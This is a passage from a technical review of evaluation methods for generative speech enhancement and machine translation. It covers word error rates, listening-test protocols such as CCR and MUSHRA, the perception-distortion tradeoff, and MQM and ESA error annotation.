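BSRNN, a discriminative system in the same comparison, had a word error rate of 18.6%, slightly lower than that of Metis, but its DNSMOS was 2.91, half a point below that of Metis. BSRNN visibly distorted the sound spectrum, which lowered its DNSMOS.

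Listeners' preferences did not fully match the predictor's scores. Li and colleagues asked 22 people with a background in audio processing to choose between enhanced clips without hearing the original. Most preferred the researchers' own system, BaME, to Metis. The clips came from a different test set, and the participants may have been judging sound quality rather than word errors.

### Clean speech with the right words

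Generative systems can produce clean-sounding speech without sacrificing word accuracy. On the recordings where Metis did badly, BaME had a word error rate of 6.4% and a DNSMOS of 3.39. L3-SE, another recent system, achieved 8.3% and 3.43. BaME also preserved the speaker's voice better than the other systems did, with a similarity of 0.85. L3-SE scored 0.66, slightly below the untreated input.

Part of BaME's accuracy comes from WavLM, a speech model trained to fill in masked stretches of audio. Rong and colleagues had the idea first. They retrained WavLM to recover the features of clean speech from noisy recordings and used those features to guide their system, PASE. On their test set, PASE had a word error rate of 7.5% and a predicted SIG of 3.48. When Li and colleagues added the same kind of guidance to an earlier version of BaME, the word error rate fell from 9.2% to 4.3%, and predicted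 quality rose slightly.

PASE did less well on the recordings with room echo, where Li and colleagues measured a word error rate of 10.1% and a DNSMOS of 2.70. Better systems don't fix the flaw in DNSMOS, though. BaME and Metis differ by only 0.04 points on it, and the higher-scoring system makes three times as many word errors.

Shetu and colleagues found that hallucination was limited unless the noise was very strong. They tested six generative systems trained for heavy noise:

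| Speech level relative to noise | Word error rate, untreated | Word error rate, enhanced | Phone similarity, untreated | Phone similarity, enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −7 to −4 dB | 89% | 39–62% | 55% | 81–85% |
| −3 to 0 dB | 39% | 26–39% | 69% | 89–92% |

Two of the six systems did not improve word error rate in the milder noise, although their phone similarity rose by at least 20 percentage points. Below −7 dB, where the noise has more than five times the power of the speech, results became much worse and the systems added sounds that were not in the original. This fits the voicemail example, since a system has to guess more when less of the speech is left.

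These gains seem to conflict with the transcription test by de Oliveira and colleagues, in which every system made speech harder for people to understand. But Shetu and colleagues used heavier noise, which left more room for improvement, and trained their systems for it. They also measured the results with a recogniser and a phone classifier instead of human listeners.

### How far can a recogniser stand in for a listener?

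Recognisers and people don't make mistakes on the same recordings. De Oliveira and colleagues found that Parakeet, a recogniser trained on about 120,000 hours of speech, got 95.0% of the words right on untreated noisy clips, compared with 85.6% for people. A recogniser can also use context to guess a garbled word, which hides the damage. Whisper, the recogniser that Li and colleagues used, sometimes outputs words that nobody said or repeats text. In one case, it inserted so many extra words that its word accuracy was −2,061%.

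Phone similarity has the opposite weakness. In the same experiment, people understood the untreated noisy clips best, but those clips had a phone similarity of only 59%, lower than any enhanced version. System 13 also had higher phone similarity than the untreated input in the URGENT results, but this is not good evidence that it made speech easier to understand. Comparisons between enhancement systems are more reliable, because phone similarity ranked the five systems in nearly the same order as human transcribers did.

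Parakeet and most of the Whisper models ranked the seven conditions, including clean and noisy speech, in the same order as people did. Agreement was weaker for individual clips, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.87. A recogniser is therefore more reliable for comparing systems than for checking whether a particular message is correct.

The figures for Metis are also less reliable because Li and colleagues had no written transcripts and used Whisper's own transcription of the clean speech as the reference. De Oliveira and colleagues found that this shortcut raised word accuracy by roughly 2 percentage points, far less than the 11-point gap between Metis and the untreated input. They also found that processing noisy clips with SGMSE+ lowered word accuracy by 16.2 points for a large Whisper model and 16.6 points for people. Human listeners may therefore lose about as many words as Whisper did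 with Metis, although nobody in the Metis comparison asked listeners to write down what they heard.

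## What changes when raters can compare an output with the original?

A listener who can compare the output with the original voicemail can catch the change from "nine" to "five". But the comparison also affects how people judge faults they could hear without the original, and sometimes makes them more lenient.

### Two telephone tests with a reference

P.800, the ITU standard for telephone listening tests, includes degradation category rating (DCR) and comparison category rating (CCR). The edition in force, *Methods for subjective determination of transmission quality* (1996), added CCR.

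In a DCR trial, the listener hears the clean original, then the same sentence after processing, and grades the second clip. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, gives a five-point scale on which 5 means no audible loss, 4 means a loss the listener can hear but doesn't mind, and 3 down to 1 mean increasing annoyance.

The top grade in degradation category rating (DCR) means that nothing was audibly lost, so DCR can't record an improvement. It may also miss a wrong word that the listener has noticed. A listener who hears "five" in one recording and "nine" in the other may not consider a clearly spoken word an annoying degradation.

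In CCR, listeners aren't told which clip is the original. *Speech Quality Assessment in Crowdsourcing* (Naderi, Möller and Cutler, 2021) describes a procedure in which the listener hears the two clips in random order and rates the second against the first, from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). Researchers reverse the sign when the original came second, so every score describes the processed clip. For example, if the processed clip comes first and the listener answers +2, the recorded score is −2.

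Listeners can rate either clip as better, so CCR works for systems that improve speech as well as for those that damage it. The drawback is that listeners can't tell which clip to treat as correct. Because the question is about quality, someone who hears a clear "nine" in one clip and an equally clear "five" in the other might reasonably answer "about the same".

The method also confuses some people. In Naderi and colleagues' first online version, listeners could play the clips in any order, and some rated the clip they had heard last against the other one. The second version plays both clips in a fixed order, with one second of silence between them.

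### A reference can make a fault seem smaller

Naderi and colleagues compared online CCR scores for 48 processing conditions with laboratory ACR scores, for which listeners heard each clip alone. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.86, but seven conditions ranked very differently in the two tests. Without those seven, the correlation was 0.96.

Three of the seven show the pattern (rank 1 is the best of 48):

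| Damage to the speech | Rank when heard alone | Rank when compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps from 20% lost data | 48 | 22 |
| Gaps from 2% lost data | 14 | 2 |
| Only frequencies from 500 to 2,500 Hz kept | 25 | 37 |

The clip with the most gaps rose from last place to the middle of the ranking when listeners could compare it with the original. Naderi and colleagues suggest that the gaps bothered these listeners less because they already knew what the speaker was saying. Across all 48 conditions, a software estimate of how broken-up the speech sounded correlated at 0.66 with the shift in rank.

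A reference may help listeners catch a replaced word, but it may also hide how much a missing word hurts comprehension, because listeners can fill the gap from the reference. Someone who receives a voicemail has no reference to fill it from. A reference-anchored test is therefore a poor substitute for asking people to write down what they heard.

Coloration, the muffled or thin quality of a filtered voice, had the opposite effect. Listeners seem to judge it more harshly when they can hear the original. This finding is weaker, because coloration was the main fault in only two of the seven conditions and did not correlate significantly with the shift in rank across all 48. Noise and loudness made no significant difference.

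Ratings also depend on what listeners expect. Naderi and colleagues ran another CCR test three times with different online participants, and the results correlated at about 0.94 between runs but at only 0.17 with a 1990s laboratory test of the same clips. The laboratory listeners had barely marked down added background noise, giving it −0.13 at worst. Naderi and colleagues suspect that these listeners used one ear in a noisy room and expected a telephone call to sound like that. They could make the same comparison as the online participants, but apparently didn't regard the noise as a fault.

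### MUSHRA puts every version on one screen

MUSHRA, which stands for multi-stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor, comes from broadcasting. Engineers use it for sound of middling quality, such as heavily compressed audio. ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015) gives the example of a trial with eight systems:

1. The listener can play the original, labelled as such, at any time.
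2. They switch freely between it and 11 unlabelled clips. Eight are the systems' outputs, one is a hidden copy of the original, and two are anchors, made by filtering out everything above about 3.5 kHz or 7 kHz.
3. They give each unlabelled clip a score from 0 to 100, on a scale with five equal bands from "bad" to "excellent".

Because listeners in a MUSHRA trial can switch freely between clips, they can compare systems directly with each other. This helps when two systems both sound very different from the original but only slightly different from each other, since a listener who compares each one only with the original can easily miss the smaller difference. It also makes each score depend partly on the other clips in the trial.

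Researchers use the hidden copy of the original to check whether listeners are reliable. They exclude anyone who scores it below 90 on more than 15% of the items, or scores the 7 kHz anchor above 90 that often. The check is less fair when a system is nearly perfect. AudioLabs Erlangen's *Audio Content and Subjective Evaluation* explains that listeners may then give 100 to the wrong clip and mark down the original. The ITU has a different method for such small impairments.

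MUSHRA's anchors help listeners use the scale consistently, but ITU warns that they can also affect the results and should resemble the faults under test. The two standard anchors are low-pass filtered copies of the reference, which sound duller but contain the same words. They therefore don't show listeners where to rate a wrong word produced by a generative speech enhancer. If the original word was "nine", a listener might rate a crisp "five" well above a muffled "nine". A MUSHRA test for hallucination would need a different anchor, perhaps a clean recording in which the experimenter has replaced one word.

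By default, ITU has raters grade "basic audio quality", which it defines as any and all detected differences between the clip and the reference. This definition makes MUSHRA a test of fidelity, despite the word "quality". However, a changed word, a hiss and a duller voice all affect the same score. ITU advises against grading several attributes in one trial because raters may become overburdened or confused. Experimenters who want separate scores should use separate trials, much as in P.835, where listeners hear the clip again for each scale.

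A newer ITU method, BS.2132, keeps MUSHRA's multi-clip screen but provides no reference. In a 2024 mailing-list post, *MUSHRA test with open reference; and then without open reference*, Biberger describes separate pages for separate attributes. The post mentions no study that directly compares BS.2132 results with MUSHRA results. Such a study would be a good way to measure how the reference affects ratings.

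### Quality without the original, similarity with it

Some recent tests of generative speech enhancers combine ratings made with and without a reference. Li and colleagues recruited 22 people for two preference tests of 20 trials each. In the quality test, already described, they chose between two enhanced clips without hearing the original. In the similarity test, they could also hear the clean recording, and chose the clip closer to it in words, voice and other acoustic details. They could answer "equal" in either test.

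Listeners preferred Li and colleagues' own system, BaME, to all five competitors in both tests. Its margins over Metis and UniPASE were especially large in the similarity test. Metis had made many word errors and changed the speaker's voice, so its poor result is unsurprising.

On the echoing recordings that supplied the similarity clips, UniPASE had a word error rate of 8.2%, not far from BaME's 6.4%. But its software-measured similarity to the speaker was 0.58, compared with 0.85 for BaME and 0.70 for the untreated input. Listeners were therefore probably reacting more to a changed voice than to wrong words. Without the original, someone who didn't know the speaker would have been unlikely to notice the change.

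It is tempting to read the larger margins as the effect of adding a reference, but the design doesn't allow it. The quality clips came from the URGENT 2025 challenge and the similarity clips from an older test set with strong room echo. The question changed too. A cleaner experiment would put the same pairs of clips through three set-ups:

| Set-up | Question | Original available? |
|---|---|---|
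| A | Which sounds better? | No |
| B | Which sounds better? | Yes |
| C | Which is more like the original? | Yes |

The difference between A and B would show the effect of the reference, and the difference between B and C would show the effect of the question.

In *StuPASE*, Rong, Gao and colleagues (2026) used rating scales instead of preferences. They chose 70 very noisy recordings and had native English speakers rate the enhanced versions online. A pool of 419 listeners rated the quality of the clips from 1 to 5 without the clean original, and each clip received six ratings. A pool of 349 listeners rated how similar the speaker's voice was to the voice in the clean original, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (identical), and each clip received five ratings. The paper does not report whether anyone took part in both tests.

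| | Quality, original hidden | Speaker similarity, original available | Speaker similarity, software |
|---|---|---|---|
| StuPASE | 4.19 | 3.98 | 0.68 |
| SenSE | 3.59 | 3.68 | 0.68 |

The two systems scored equally on the software's measure of faithfulness to the speaker, but listeners rated StuPASE 0.30 points higher. Rong and colleagues take this as evidence that its advantage is clearer to people. That may be right, since the software could easily miss something that listeners hear. But a halo effect would produce the same result if listeners judged the cleaner voice to be more like the clean original. Using different listeners for the two questions stops one answer from influencing the other, but the sound of the clip can still influence both.

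Neither scale measures whether the output keeps the original words, so a system that turned "nine" into "five" in exactly the right voice would deserve full marks for speaker similarity. Rong and colleagues checked the words with a speech recogniser. StuPASE had a word error rate of 11.6% on the larger set from which the clips came, compared with 12.7% for SenSE.

*AuraSE* reports a test on real recordings, which have no clean original. Fifteen experienced listeners compared enhanced clips with their noisy inputs. The clips came from 40 inputs and five systems, and each clip received at least five ratings. Listeners gave each clip a single score from 1 to 5 that covered clarity, faithful content, the speaker's voice, hallucination, leftover noise and distortion.

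| System | Composite score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AuraSE, after preference training | 3.74 | ±0.13 |
| AuraSE, before preference training | 3.60 | ±0.13 |
| AnyEnhance | 3.43 | ±0.16 |
| PASE | 3.33 | ±0.15 |
| FlowSE | 2.79 | ±0.18 |

Unlike in most quality tests, listeners were told to watch for changes in meaning and speaker. But readers can't tell from the composite score what the listeners noticed. AnyEnhance made more word errors than PASE on the researchers' synthetic recordings (13.0% against 10.4% with echo), but scored about the same in the listening test. Perhaps listeners missed the errors, or the gap didn't carry over to real recordings, or listeners noticed the errors but liked something else about AnyEnhance enough to make up for them. Separate scores for words, voice and noise would have narrowed this down, and listeners already had to consider all three.

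### Why images face the same trade-off

Software that restores a blurred photograph or decodes a heavily compressed one has to estimate missing detail. Blau and Michaeli explain in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (2018) why the most natural-looking estimate may not be the most accurate.

Call the original image X, the degraded version Y and the restored image X̂. Their theory uses two measures:

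- Distortion is E[Δ(X, X̂)], the average difference between each restored image and its own original. Δ could be the squared difference between pixels, for example.
- Perceptual quality depends on d(p_X, p_X̂), the distance between the distribution of original images and the distribution of restored ones. A distance of zero means that the restored images, taken as a whole, are statistically indistinguishable from real ones.

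Measuring distortion requires the matching original. Measuring perceptual quality requires only a knowledge of what real images look like. The trade-off is the function

P(D) = min d(p_X, p_X̂), subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D

where the minimum covers every restoration method that receives only Y. P(D) is the closest that the outputs can come to looking real if the average distortion must not exceed D. It never rises as D increases, and Blau and Michaeli show that it is convex for distances d that are convex in the distribution of restored images. On the falling part of the curve, anyone who wants less distortion must accept less natural images.

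A single pixel is enough to see the reason. Suppose it was either black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, and the degraded image gives no clue which. Here are three ways to fill it in:

| Restored pixel | Mean squared error | Squared distance from the real distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Always mid-grey (0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Dark grey (0.25) or light grey (0.75), at random | 0.3125 | 0.0625 |
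| Black or white, at random | 0.50 | 0 |

The last column gives the squared Wasserstein distance, which here is the average squared change in brightness needed to turn the restored pixels into a realistic mix of black and white. Mid-grey has the smallest error, but no real pixel in this example is grey. Choosing black or white at random looks entirely real but is wrong half the time. Speech enhancement involves the same choice between a blurred word and a clear one that may be wrong.

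The doubling of the error from 0.25 to 0.50 is not specific to this example. Given Y, outputting the average of all possible originals gives the lowest mean squared error. A method that instead draws one possible original at random produces an image that varies around this average as much as the true original does, and independently of it. The two variances add, so the expected squared error is twice the minimum.

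The theory limits only the best possible methods. A system above the curve can improve in both respects at once, so BaME could beat its competitors on both quality and similarity without contradicting the theory. But Li and colleagues saw a mild trade-off when they tuned BaME. Training only for perceptual quality gave a predicted quality score (UTMOS) of 4.16, a speaker similarity of 0.81 and a word error rate of 6.9% on the echoing recordings. Adding a fidelity objective raised speaker similarity to 0.85 and lowered the word error rate to 6.4%, but the quality score fell to 4.04.

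Human ratings don't measure quite the same things as these formulas. A person who sees one restored image can judge whether it looks real, but d describes a whole population of images. A program that always produced the same convincing face would pass many individual inspections and still have a very large d. People's idea of distortion is also far from squared pixel error. They might not care that every blade of grass has moved, but would care a lot if a digit on a number plate had changed.

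Still, the theory gives reason to expect that showing viewers the original can reverse a ranking. Viewers who see only the outputs would tend to choose sharp, plausible detail, but comparing it with the original could reveal that it was invented. A non-exhaustive search found no study from 2025 or 2026 in which viewers judged the same restored or compressed images with and without the original, so it is unclear how often such reversals happen.

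Video researchers have long had methods for showing viewers the original. NTIA mentions that tests for the MPEG compression standards use the DCR procedure with the ACR labels, from "excellent" to "bad". Unlike the usual DCR labels, these don't mention degradation, so a viewer could grade how good the second clip looks instead of how degraded it is compared with the original.

### When no clean original exists

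A voicemail left beside a busy road has no clean copy for raters to compare with the output. Tests that add artificial noise to clean recordings do have a clean copy, but they don't use the recordings that people need to repair. The alternative is to use the degraded input as the anchor, as in the AuraSE test.

Raters can use the noisy input to catch a wrong word only if they can still hear the original word in it. This comparison therefore helps least in heavy noise, where hallucination is most likely.

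Comparison category rating (CCR) leaves listeners to weigh cleanliness and fidelity privately. In *On Crowdsourcing-Design with Comparison Category Rating for Evaluating Speech Enhancement Algorithms*, Suárez, Laroche and colleagues (2023) ran a CCR test with noisy inputs as the anchor. They played 240 noisy clips through Teams, Zoom and Amazon Chime and had 216 online workers compare the results with the inputs. Screening left 5,008 votes.

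The votes formed two humps instead of one. Some workers tended to rate the processed speech as better than the noisy input, while others tended to rate it as worse. Suárez and colleagues then checked how well the positive and negative scores each correlated with two automatic quality predictors:

| Predictor | Positive scores | Negative scores |
|---|---|---|
| DNSMOS, background | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 3QUEST, background | 0.43 | 0.05 |
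| DNSMOS, speech | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| 3QUEST, speech | 0.31 | 0.62 |

Positive scores followed the background predictions more closely, and negative scores followed the speech predictions. Suárez and colleagues conclude that one group of listeners rewarded noise removal while the other penalised damage to the voice. This is plausible, but they inferred it from software scores, and dividing the data by the sign of the answer would produce two groups in any case. Asking the listeners to rate speech and background separately would have been a more direct test. If they are right, the average describes few of the listeners, even though all had the same anchor.

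### When the original has faults of its own

A reference can contain what a system should remove. The training targets for PASE, the predecessor of StuPASE, included the first 50 milliseconds of simulated room reflections, a common practice in the field. When training StuPASE, Rong and colleagues found that such targets could sound echoing. Retraining PASE on recordings without the added reflections raised its predicted quality (UTMOS) from 1.61 to 3.23 on echoing speech and reduced word errors from 9.8% to 8.0%.

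Those recordings were training targets, but the designer of a listening test faces the same choice. A system that removes reflections is less faithful if the reference contains them and more faithful if the reference is dry. Researchers should therefore state which version of the recording they count as the original. They may also have to repair that version first. Rong and colleagues, for example, ran one widely used speech collection through a noise remover before using it as a target.

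### When the output is better than the original

Anchored tests can also penalize a real improvement. DCR has no grade above "inaudible", and in MUSHRA any detected difference counts as a loss of quality. A MUSHRA listener who prefers the processed clips can express that only by marking down the hidden original, but the screening rule excludes listeners who often score it below 90 from the analysis.

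The choice of protocol can matter for current systems. On test recordings with noise but no echo, StuPASE's output scored 3.42 on DNSMOS and the clean originals scored 3.28. On UTMOS the order was reversed, with 3.99 for the output and 4.14 for the originals. Listeners would therefore have to judge whether the processing improved on the originals, but not with DCR or MUSHRA, which both assume that the original is best.

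Comparison Category Rating (CCR) lets raters judge the output better or worse than the original. So does a method that the Video Quality Experts Group (VQEG) chose for a test of television pictures. Viewers see the source and the processed clip twice, in an order they don't know, and grade both on a continuous scale, so the processed clip can score higher than the source.

These designs avoid penalizing improvements by hiding which version is the original, so, like CCR, they are weak at catching a changed word or detail. To catch such changes, raters need a labelled original and a narrower question. Listeners in StuPASE judged only whether the voice was the same, so in principle removing noise did not lower a system's score. A tester could likewise ask whether two clips contain the same words. A listener can answer "yes" even when the processed clip sounds better than the original, and can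 grade its sound in another trial with the original hidden.

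## How does MQM turn marked translation errors into scores?

Translation researchers distinguish adequacy from fluency. Adequacy is how much of the source text's meaning a translation keeps, so it is a kind of fidelity. Fluency is how well the translation reads in its new language, which is a kind of cleanliness. Researchers first rated each quality on its own scale, then later switched to a single judgement. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) brought the split back in another form. Raters mark individual errors, and a formula turns the marks into a score.

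### Two scales that rose and fell together

WMT began in 2006 as a yearly workshop on machine translation and is now a conference. It runs a contest in which people rate the competing systems. In 2006 and 2007, they graded each translated sentence on two scales:

| Grade | Adequacy: how much of the meaning is there? | Fluency, for translations into English |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | All | Flawless English |
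| 4 | Most | Good English |
| 3 | Much | Non-native English |
| 2 | Little | Disfluent English |
| 1 | None | Incomprehensible |

In *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007) found that systems that did well on one of these scales usually did well on the other. Across 12 sets of results, the rank correlation between the two scales ranged from 0.71 to 1.00 and averaged 0.89. The researchers concluded that people seemed to have trouble separating the two qualities, and that the distinction might be false.

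The correlations don't fully support that conclusion. They compare average scores for whole systems, between five and eight at a time. A poor system tends to lose meaning and also produce bad prose, so the scales would correlate even if raters kept them perfectly apart. Rankings can also hide differences between a system's scores on the two scales. Saarland University's system scored higher on fluency than adequacy in all ten sets of results that included it, yet it came last on both scales in nine of them. Raters apparently noticed that its translations were more fluent than accurate.

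Low agreement between raters was a more serious problem. Two people gave the same sentence the same fluency grade 40% of the time, when random choices among five grades would match 20% of the time. The kappa statistic rescales agreement so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

κ = (0.40 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.25

For adequacy, kappa was 0.23. Even when the same person graded a sentence twice, the two adequacy grades matched only 57% of the time. Raters had no guidance on how to quantify meaning, or on how many grammatical mistakes separated a 3 from a 4, so many made up their own rules. When Callison-Burch and colleagues asked people to rank whole translations against each other, kappa rose to 0.37 and the work went faster.

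WMT made ranking its official method in 2008. In 2017 it replaced ranking with direct assessment, a single score from 0 to 100 (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024, *Error Span Annotation*). By then researchers were recommending that raters focus on adequacy and that fluency be used only to break ties. WMT had thus solved the agreement problem partly by no longer recording fluency separately.

### Marking an error

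Under MQM, raters mark what is wrong with a sentence instead of deciding whether it keeps "most" or "much" of the meaning. The framework came out of European Union projects that ran from 2012 to 2018, and it provides a large tree of error types from which users choose the branches they need. Freitag, Foster and colleagues adapted it for general machine translation in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021). In their version, professional translators work through a document in segments of one or more sentences, with the source text alongside the translation.

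For each error, the rater takes three steps:

1. Highlight the words that are wrong. Two mistranslated words in a sentence count as two errors. If the translation leaves something out, there is nothing in it to highlight, so the rater highlights the missing words in the source.
2. Choose a category from the tree.
3. Choose a severity.

The main branches of the tree are:

| Branch | Types of error |
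|---|---|
| Accuracy | Addition, omission, mistranslation, untranslated text |
| Fluency | Punctuation, spelling, grammar, register, inconsistency, garbled characters |
| Terminology | Term wrong for the context, term used inconsistently |
| Style | Awkward wording |
| Locale convention | Wrong format for an address, currency, date, name, telephone number or time |

MQM also has labels for other errors, for faults in the source, and for "non-translation", which means a segment is too garbled for the rater to pick out individual errors.

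An error is major if it may confuse or mislead the reader, either because it changes the meaning significantly or because it's in a prominent place. It is minor if readers would notice it but wouldn't be misled. Raters can also record a personal preference as neutral, which adds no penalty.

An error's severity doesn't depend on its branch. Freitag and colleagues give the example of leaving the comma out of "Let's eat, grandma". This is a punctuation error, which belongs under fluency, but it counts as major because it changes the meaning. The fluency branch can therefore contain a few errors that damage fidelity. When one stretch of text has several errors, the rater records only the worst, or, if they are equally bad, the one whose category comes first in the tree. Accuracy comes before fluency in the tree, so some fluency errors go unrecorded when they share a stretch of text with an accuracy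 error.

### From marks to a number

Each mark then costs a fixed number of points:

| Severity | Category | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Non-translation | 25 |
| Major | Anything else | 5 |
| Minor | Punctuation | 0.1 |
| Minor | Anything else | 1 |
| Neutral | Any | 0 |

A segment's score is the sum of its error points, averaged over the raters. A system's score is the average of its segment scores. A perfect score is zero, and the worst possible score is 25, because raters mark at most five errors in a segment. Either five major errors or one non-translation results in a score of 25.

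The MQM standard recommends 10 points for a major error. Freitag and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 and repeatedly resampled their data to see how stable the ranking of systems was. They chose 5 because it gave the best balance between a stable ranking and the ability to tell systems apart. This statistical reason doesn't establish that readers find one major error exactly as bad as five minor ones.

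MQM gives minor punctuation errors, such as the wrong style of quotation mark or a stray space, a low value because they change how the text looks but not what it means, and software can easily correct them.

Suppose two translators each translate a two-segment leaflet about tablets. Translation A says to take them at five instead of nine, which is a major accuracy error. It also has two minor grammar mistakes and a misplaced comma. Translation B gets the hour right but has seven minor spelling and grammar mistakes, spread over both segments because of the limit of five errors per segment.

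| | Accuracy points | Fluency points | Total | Average per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation A | 5 | 2.1 | 7.1 | 3.55 |
| Translation B | 0 | 7 | 7 | 3.5 |

The totals are almost equal, but the accuracy column shows which leaflet might harm a patient. A developer who stores only the total loses this information, just as they would with a single overall grade.

The order of the two translations also depends on the penalty for a major error. If the penalty is *m* points, A's total is *m* + 2.1, which is worse than B's 7 when *m* is above 4.9. With the standard's penalty of 10 points, A would score 12.1 and B would be clearly better. With a penalty of 3 points, A would score 5.1 and rank above B.

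MQM weights errors mostly by explicit rules that are the same for every rater, whereas raters giving an overall grade each decide privately how much each error matters. Someone who needs translations of medical leaflets can increase the weight of accuracy errors and recalculate the scores without asking the raters to mark the translations again. But raters still decide which errors are major, so the weighting still depends partly on their private judgment.

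### Professionals re-rate the 2020 contest

Freitag and colleagues applied this protocol to translations from WMT's 2020 contest. Each text had ten translations, including three by people for English to German and two for Chinese to English. Six professional translators per language pair marked the errors, and three of them rated each segment. To see what MQM contributed, the researchers also collected simple grades from 0 to 6 from crowd workers and from a separate group of professionals.

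These are the ranks of six of the versions:

| | Original WMT ratings | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Chinese to English* | | | | |
| Human translation B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| DiDi | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| *English to German* | | | | |
| Human paraphrase | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| OPPO | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

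For Chinese to English, the original ratings correlated negatively with MQM. The original ratings ranked a professional human translation last of nine. MQM ranked the two human translations first and second, with 3.43 and 3.62 points per segment, against 5.03 for the best machine. For English to German, the gap was smaller in points but larger in proportion. The two ordinary human translations had 0.75 and 0.91 points, and the best machine had 2.02, more than twice as many.

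Linguists produced the third human version, the "human paraphrase", by rewording an existing German translation as much as they could. Crowd workers rated it below the output of two machine systems. Freitag and colleagues suggest that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check, and that having to highlight specific errors discourages raters from penalising free translations.

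The table also makes it possible to separate the effect of the raters from that of the protocol. The two middle columns use the same scale but different people, and the ranks change a great deal. The last two columns use different protocols but similar people, and the ranks are the same. Across all ten versions, professionals using the simple scale gave nearly the same ranking as professionals using MQM. So most of the change from the crowd's rankings probably came from hiring professionals, not from having them mark errors. (They also rated each segment three times rather than once, which reduces noise.)

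Freitag and colleagues argue that MQM is still needed to tell similar systems apart. DiDi and Tencent, for example, differ by 0.04 on the simple scale and by 0.29 in the table of MQM scores, but the two scales have different lengths. Relative to the gap between the best and worst of the ten versions, these differences are 9% and 12%, so this example isn't strong evidence for MQM. On single segments, the two methods agreed much less, with a Kendall correlation of about 0.5.

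The study also treats MQM as the correct answer, so MQM's low correlation with the crowd's ratings can't by itself prove the crowd wrong. Better evidence is that MQM ranked professional human translations first, as one would have expected in 2020.

Ranking systems reliably required many rated segments. In simulations with one rater per segment, reaching a Kendall correlation of 0.9 with the full study's ranking required 951 segments per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English.

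### What the branches revealed

The accuracy branch largely determined the results. Ranking the systems by accuracy points alone gave almost the same order as the full score. This partly follows from how severe the errors in each branch were:

| | Accuracy errors that were major | Fluency errors that were major |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 24.2% | 1.8% |
| Chinese to English | 69.3% | 10.5% |

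A few systems had different strengths. For English to German, Tohoku was the most accurate machine translation system, while eTranslation's German was the most fluent but had more accuracy errors. An engineer would want to work on fluency in Tohoku and accuracy in eTranslation.

Human translators made fewer errors than machines in nearly every category, but they more often added content that wasn't in the source. For Chinese to English, they also left more out. Omissions accounted for 0.65 penalty points per segment in their translations, compared with 0.51 in the machine translations. Freitag and colleagues suggest that people may sometimes sacrifice accuracy to produce a more fluent text. If so, a protocol that recorded only fluency would give those less accurate translations better scores.

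The breakdown also lets readers test the choice of weights. Punctuation errors add 0.067 points per segment to the score of Tohoku, the best machine system, five or six times as much as they add to OPPO's or eTranslation's. If minor punctuation errors counted for 1 point instead of 0.1, Tohoku's total would rise from 2.02 to about 2.6, and it would fall behind OPPO and eTranslation, which would both be at about 2.4.

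Raters didn't always put errors in the same branch. Two of the German raters gave almost the same average total, 1.79 and 1.76 points, but the first assigned 0.82 points to accuracy and the second 1.21. The first also used the "awkward style" label much more than the second, who hardly used it. They rated partly different documents, so some of the difference may come from the documents themselves. Still, it suggests that branch subtotals are less reliable than totals, at least when few raters contribute to them.

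### ESA drops the categories

MQM needs trained experts, who are expensive and, for some languages, unavailable. Kocmi and colleagues designed Error Span Annotation (ESA) for translators and bilingual speakers without this training. Raters highlight each error and label it major or minor, but don't choose an error category. Because they can highlight only the translation, they mark a special tag when something is missing. They then score the whole segment from 0 to 100, with their marks still visible.

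Kocmi and colleagues asked for this score instead of adding up points for two reasons. First, points increase with the length of the text. If a text with two major errors appears twice in a row, its points double from 10 to 20, although the translation is no worse. Second, one mistake can lead to several marks. In one example, the German translation of "I've entered the burrata dimension" used the verb for typing something in. That verb also required a different auxiliary verb, so the rater marked two words for a single misunderstanding, then gave the sentence a score of 70.

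The researchers tested ESA on 12 systems and one human translation from WMT's 2023 English-to-German contest, using the contest's own MQM ratings as the standard. ESA ranked 74 of the 78 pairs (94.9%) in the same order as the standard. A new round of MQM did equally well, even though the comparison favoured it. Agreement fell when the researchers calculated scores from the ESA error marks instead of using the raters' overall scores. The overall score that raters give after marking errors therefore seems to capture something that the marks miss.

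The number of marks varied much more than the rankings:

| | Marked errors per segment |
|---|---|
| ESA, first group | 0.45 |
| ESA, second group | 1.00 |
| MQM, repeated by Kocmi and colleagues | 0.53 |
| MQM, from the original contest | 3.37 |

The two MQM groups used nearly the same protocol on the same translations, but one marked over six times as many errors as the other. Kocmi and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the groups. An MQM score of 2 from one team may therefore mean something quite different from a 2 from another. P.835 scores have the same problem, but it is much larger for MQM.

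ESA's main loss is the distinction between accuracy and fluency errors. Under ESA, translation A of the leaflet has one major error and three minor ones, and translation B has seven minor ones. A's major error suggests a change in meaning, but it could also be a glaring grammatical mistake. And because the rater gives the overall score, the rater again weighs accuracy against fluency privately, though the marked errors are visible.

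Severity can partly substitute for the error category that ESA leaves out. In Freitag and colleagues' error counts, about 83% of the major errors in English to German were accuracy errors, as were about 77% in Chinese to English. A count of major marks is therefore a fair guide to how much meaning a system loses. Minor marks are far less informative, since roughly a third of them were accuracy errors (36% and 30%, respectively). Researchers can have someone categorise the marks later, but that adds back some of the work that ESA saves.

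Even without categories, marking errors may keep raters from being too impressed by fluent writing. In the 2023 contest, direct assessment placed the human translation in the second group of systems, while MQM placed it alone at the top. Fluency and style accounted for 60% of the errors MQM raters marked in this translation. Kocmi and colleagues think direct assessment may have penalised these errors too heavily. They also cite earlier research which found that direct assessment scores depend more on fluency than on adequacy.

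### Two translations at once, or two passes over one

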